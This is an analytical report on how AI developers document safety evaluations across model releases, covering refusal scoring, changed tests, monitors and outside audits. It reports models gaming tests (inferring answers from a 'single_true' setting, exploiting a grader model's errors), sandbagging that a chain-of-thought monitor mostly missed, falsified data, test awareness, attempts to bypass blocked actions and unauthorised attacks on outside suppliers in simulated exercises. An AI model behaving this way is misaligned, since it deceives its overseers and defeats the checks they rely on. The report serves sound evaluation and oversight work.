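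OpenAI and Anthropic now publish enough for outsiders to follow most changes in their models from one release to the next. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot, but makes changes harder to trace. Outsiders can't rank the developers by their headline results, because similar numbers often come from different tests or scoring rules.

### Which risks each developer covers

Before comparing results, a reader should check that both developers looked for the same risk. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sections on cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but Anthropic's framework has no threshold for either.

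| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not in its category for biology and chemistry | Yes | Dropped in February 2026 | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Tested, but no threshold | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Dropped in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 | Not one of the four threats in its risk reports | Yes |
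| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not one of the three dual-use categories in its card |

If xAI reports a worrying result on manipulation and OpenAI reports none, that is no evidence that Grok is the more manipulative model.

### One virology test, three scores

Two developers can also run the same test and report different scores for equally capable models. OpenAI gave its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, 322 questions on virology experiments from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model answered 55.78 percent correctly. But it refused some questions because OpenAI had trained it to, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer.

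OpenAI therefore also counted every refusal as a correct answer, which gave an upper limit of 63.11 percent. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the total. The gap between OpenAI's two figures implies that Astra refused 7.33 percent of the questions, so SecureBio's rule would turn the same answers into

55.78 / (100 − 7.33) ≈ 60.2 percent.

All three scores are far above OpenAI's threshold of 31 percent, which is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. On another test, Astra's result depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down, and its threshold is 80 percent. Astra scored 63.33 percent without an adjustment and 90 percent with refusals counted as correct, so two developers using different rules could honestly disagree about whether this model was above the threshold.

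Refusals also distort comparisons over time. When a developer trains a model to refuse more, the unadjusted score falls and OpenAI's upper limit rises, even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed. OpenAI warns that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes some large jumps mostly to the increase in refusals. Developers should publish the unadjusted score and the refusal rate, from which anyone can calculate the other two. OpenAI largely avoids the problem in its most dangerous biology tests by using a "helpful-only" version of the model.

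### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same questions

The table puts the questions from earlier sections to the two developers' main model documents of 2026.

| Question | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (3 September), with an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview (7 April) and Claude Mythos 5 (9 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Was a report out at launch? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it state a conclusion for each threshold? | Yes. Astra is Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. Sol and Luna are High, High and below High | Yes, with part of the argument in separate risk documents. Anthropic corrected one risk rating 16 days after publishing the June card |
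| Does it compare with the previous model by the same method? | In most tests | In many tests. Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.6 after finding a bug |
| Does it list method changes? | Yes, usually with a reason, but spread through the card | Yes, but without the old scores for the bug |
| Does it list new risks? | Yes, including reasoning that is harder to monitor | Yes, though two pathways described as new in June had appeared in February |
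| Does it have a changelog? | Yes, dated | Yes, dated |
| Does it report outside checks? | Yes, from at least five named organisations | METR reviewed parts of the separate risk reports |

OpenAI's card also includes a public summary of an internal report on safeguards, but unlike Anthropic's periodic risk reports, it covers only one release and the models added to it later.

### How OpenAI reported changed tests

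OpenAI explained its replacement of two biology tests particularly well. It published the old results one last time, described what was wrong with the tests, and wrote that it had been working on replacements before it began testing Astra.

In one old test, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but the test wasn't meant to reveal that. Some interim versions of the model inferred it from a setting whose name included "single_true". In the other old test, a second AI model scored the DNA sequences that the tested model designed, so the tested model could score well by learning the second model's errors.

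On the two old tests, Astra scored 0 and 11.27 percent, below the 7.6 and 13.7 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a new test of predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.30, against a threshold of 0.60. Astra is below the threshold on both old tests and all the new ones, so replacing the tests didn't change OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI calls the new thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

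The cybersecurity section is less complete. OpenAI retired two saturated tests without giving Astra's scores on them. It also changed the scoring of ExploitBench, in which models turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI writes that the changes raise scores slightly but does not say by how much. Astra scored 100 percent, perhaps partly from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it instead. In response, OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version.

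Giving two models the same test doesn't always make the comparison fair. In one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 97.3 percent of high-risk biology requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8 percent. OpenAI had built the test from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, so a low score for Sol was almost guaranteed. Prompts designed to defeat Astra would make Astra look worse. OpenAI acknowledges that it selected the prompts this way, and it took half of them from an attacker it hadn't used in training, which helps to show that Astra had not just learned one attacker's style. A fairer measure of progress would also include prompts that weren't selected to defeat either model.

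Differences in test difficulty also affect comparisons between companies. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that models did almost perfectly on its standard test of forbidden content, so the test was no longer informative. OpenAI now uses difficult conversations based on real use, including cases that its existing models handled badly. A competitor that kept an easy test would report far fewer errors.

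### Fewer warnings from a weaker monitor

To compare how often its models misbehave, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It had each model continue from the same point, with simulated tools, and a monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour. OpenAI had expanded the monitor's categories from 6 to 11, so the counts aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. But it reran the old model under the new categories, as developers should after such a change.

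Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 percent fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two counts are independent, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is roughly 30 to 69 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

However, the monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's reveals less than Sol's. Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of serious misbehaviour by Sol but only 60 percent by Astra. The true counts would be about 81 and 57, a 30 percent reduction instead of 53 percent. These detection rates are invented, but OpenAI could estimate the real ones by planting known misbehaviour in both models' records. OpenAI tells readers to consider the limits of monitoring in its general discussion of alignment, but it should have repeated that warning alongside the 53 percent figure.

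OpenAI was frank about the decline itself. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, lists reduced "monitorability" among the seven most important facts about the release. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

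This finding weakens every conclusion that depends on a low score, including the conclusion that Astra is below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to, and such evidence would be hard to get. OpenAI should still have explained next to each conclusion how much that conclusion depended on the model having tried. Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.6 when it claimed separately that the model was unable to undermine its own assessment, so that METR could dispute that claim.

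Another weakness of the self-improvement conclusion is that OpenAI says Astra scored below its threshold but doesn't give the threshold in the text. Astra scored 78.05 percent, or 32 of 41, on a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research. With so few bugs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 88 percent, so readers need to know how close the score is to the threshold.

### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

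The outside results in OpenAI's card are valuable partly because they don't all support the company's conclusions. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI took the more cautious reading of the evidence and rated the model Critical after its own experts watched Astra break into a hardened operating-system kernel and a widely used browser.

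Apollo Research tested Astra for deception over three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning identified the situation as a test in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

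The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. The model attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

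OpenAI calls Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" in its headline summary. The institute's result neither supports nor contradicts that claim, because the card gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same exercises. A developer that invites outsiders to test a new model should also ask them to run the same test on the previous model.

### Following OpenAI's updates

OpenAI's change log is better than its earlier practice. In April 2026, OpenAI recorded an update to the GPT-5.5 card in one sentence. The Astra card has six dated entries from its first four weeks, and OpenAI repeats most of them in the affected sections.

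Three of OpenAI's changes still leave gaps in the record. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding a misconfiguration, but didn't keep the old scores. It removed a plot comparing models "to reduce confusion", although a corrected caption or a link to the old version would have preserved the evidence. It also updated five alignment tests and scored the models again without explaining what it had changed. On one of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5 percent of runs on the old version and 7.3 percent on the new one. Astra never tried to on either version, so the update didn't affect its result, but readers can't tell why it made Sol's worse.

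The larger problem is the number of documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card, and two later updates cover GPT-6 Luna. To understand Luna, a reader needs the main Astra card for descriptions of the tests, its appendix for the results, the GPT-5.6 card for the safeguards, and both updates. A page for each model with its current conclusions and links to these documents would save readers a lot of work.

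OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub could partly serve this purpose. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as explaining that system cards describe results at launch, while the hub lets it share them on an ongoing basis. This is useful for models that change after release, provided each figure has a date and a test version. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Such scores help customers choose between models today, but they can't show whether the launch report was right.

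### Google DeepMind's cards and safety reports

On its framework page, Google DeepMind directs readers to separate safety reports for the full results of its severe-risk evaluations and to model cards for summaries.

A separate report gives a developer room to explain its reasoning. In its November 2025 Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes how it chose scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritize. A later report could show whether their order had changed, even if the estimates were rough.

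The cards are harder to follow over time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) states that the company may update them "from time-to-time", for example with new evaluations after it revises the model. A score could therefore change under the same model name because the company changed the model, the test or both.

Google DeepMind's index of more than 50 model cards gives at most one date for each card. It dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025 and doesn't show that Google had released a preview in March and published the first card three weeks later. It dates the Gemini 4 Argon card 13 October 2026, but 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) reports the announcement on 30 September, with restricted initial access. Google may have published the card two weeks late, or it may have published it on time and updated it in October. A column for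 the first publication date would settle this, and links to old versions would show what had changed.

Google DeepMind gives even closely related models their own cards, including Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, all dated between May and September 2026. In 2025, Google planned to publish its fuller report only once per model family. Bankson, a governance expert quoted in Fortune, feared that specialised versions would get no separate results, although they can behave very differently from the original. Separate cards partly address this concern, but it still applies to any version whose severe-risk results appear only as a summary in its card.

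### xAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek

xAI's card for Grok 4.20, dated 7 April 2026, separates how the model behaves from what it is able to do. The first part covers malicious use and loss of control. The second covers weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, under the company's own safety framework. This is a helpful division because training a model to refuse should improve the first set of results without reducing the abilities in the second. xAI offers the model in two modes, one of them with a single agent, and advertises its ability to use several agents together. Several agents may well do better than one on a hard cybersecurity task, so a reader comparing Grok 4.20 with its successor should check that both scores come from the same mode.

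Meta has moved from a short model card to a dedicated safety document. Fortune described its card for Llama 4 in 2025 as similar in length and detail to Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Muse Spark, released in April 2026, Meta published a *Safety & Preparedness Report*. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis on a personal website, examines this report alongside documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It proposes a good standard for all of them, which is that an outsider should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Otherwise, however detailed the document is, the reader gets only a summary of the company's judgement. A longer report makes it easier for Meta to meet this standard, but readers will be able to see a trend only if Meta repeats the Muse Spark tests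 on later Muse models.

Mistral has signed the EU Code of Practice, so the AI Office may hold a full Model Report on one of its models even if none of it is public. A signatory that publishes no report may therefore still have made a risk assessment.

The evidence on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, is older. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies, records "None" for DeepSeek R1 under biological and chemical risks. It lists more than ten evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, with comparisons to people and other AI models, and a moderate level of detail for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The DeepSeek entry covers only what the company had published about one model by July 2025, so it can't show whether DeepSeek ran tests privately or what it has done for later models.

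### What studies of documentation have measured

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. More than 90 percent of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

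The inconsistent names make it hard for software to find the same information in every card. Mamirov and colleagues propose a common set of 20 to 30 fields that computers can read. They also observe that developers rarely update the documents after major changes, and that version records are ad hoc or missing. Their figures cover section names and completeness, but not how often cards are out of date.

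They then built an automated system to score documentation. It searches the web for information on each item, three language models independently classify that information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored about 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60 percent.

The documents lost the most points on safety topics. Each topic is worth four points per model, or 200 across the 50 models, and the documents lost 148 on deceptive behaviour, 124 on invented facts and 116 on child safety.

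The cost is low enough that anyone could repeat the exercise every month. If the three language models were each wrong 20 percent of the time, independently, their majority vote would be wrong about 10 percent of the time. The vote is probably less reliable than that, because all three read the same search results and will probably make the same mistake when the search misses a document. Mamirov and colleagues validated the system by running it on many kinds of models. This shows that it can handle different formats, but comparing its scores with those of human experts would be a much better test of accuracy.

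The May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index used information that developers supplied directly, which can give a more accurate picture of the companies that cooperate. Mamirov and colleagues argue that an index should count only what is public, because regulators and users can't act on information they can't find. They are right when the aim is to judge a published risk report, because an index that lets companies fill gaps privately measures their willingness to answer questions as well as the quality of their reports.

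### What the scores miss

The *AI Transparency Atlas* gives up to two of its 100 points for stating a model's version and up to one for describing how the model developed from earlier versions. It has no separate item for changes to tests or thresholds, or for corrected findings. A developer could therefore score 99 without reporting any changes since its last model.

Timing hardly affects the results either. xAI published its Grok 4 card six weeks after release, but a later search would find it as easily as a card published on launch day. Depth is also hard to capture on a three-step scale. Mamirov and colleagues considered OpenAI's safety evaluation sections for GPT-5 the most extensive of the five they reviewed, yet OpenAI isn't among the four companies they list at about 80 percent.

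A score for disclosure also can't show whether the disclosure is true or sufficient. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described its biological classifiers in detail when they weren't running on contractor traffic. A scorer would have given that description full marks. METR had to examine the survey behind the same report's chapter on automated research to find that the chapter's evidence was inadequate. Counting tests has a similar flaw. OpenAI is considering retiring two more biology tests because they may be saturated, which would lower its count without making its evidence much weaker.

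The choice of weights can also change the ranking. Mamirov and colleagues refer to 23 subsections, but their published table lists 36 individually weighted items. A card that omitted only weapons and cyber risk would lose 10 points under those weights, but about 5.6 if every item counted equally. They reasonably argue that equal weights hide the gaps that matter most. But when the weights or items of an index change, its maintainers should rescore the previous year's documents under the new rules, just as a developer should rescore an old model. Otherwise a company's ranking could change even if its documents stayed the same.

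Candid reporting can also make a developer look worse than one that reports nothing. The *AI Transparency Atlas* method gives developers points for describing deceptive behaviour in detail, even if the results are bad, but press coverage may not reward such disclosure. In *GPT-6 Astra*, written for the technology site eWeek the day after launch, Gonzales (2026) called Astra's reduced monitorability an "uncomfortable tradeoff" and explained why the model was controversial. The coverage was fair, since the finding is important, but a competitor that had never measured monitorability would have avoided it. Anyone comparing developers should therefore treat a missing result as unknown and ask the company for it, instead of counting it in the company's favour.

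A shared record of known problems would help readers compare developers' reports. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving each fixed AI safety flaw a public identifier, like the numbers security researchers use for software vulnerabilities. If OpenAI published an identifier for a jailbreak it had fixed, readers could ask Google, Meta and xAI whether their models had the same weakness. The idea is only a proposal, and publishing details too early could help attackers.

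The best evidence for comparing the models themselves comes from an outside organisation that runs the same test on several companies' models, with the same settings and the same treatment of refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to publish such results side by side.
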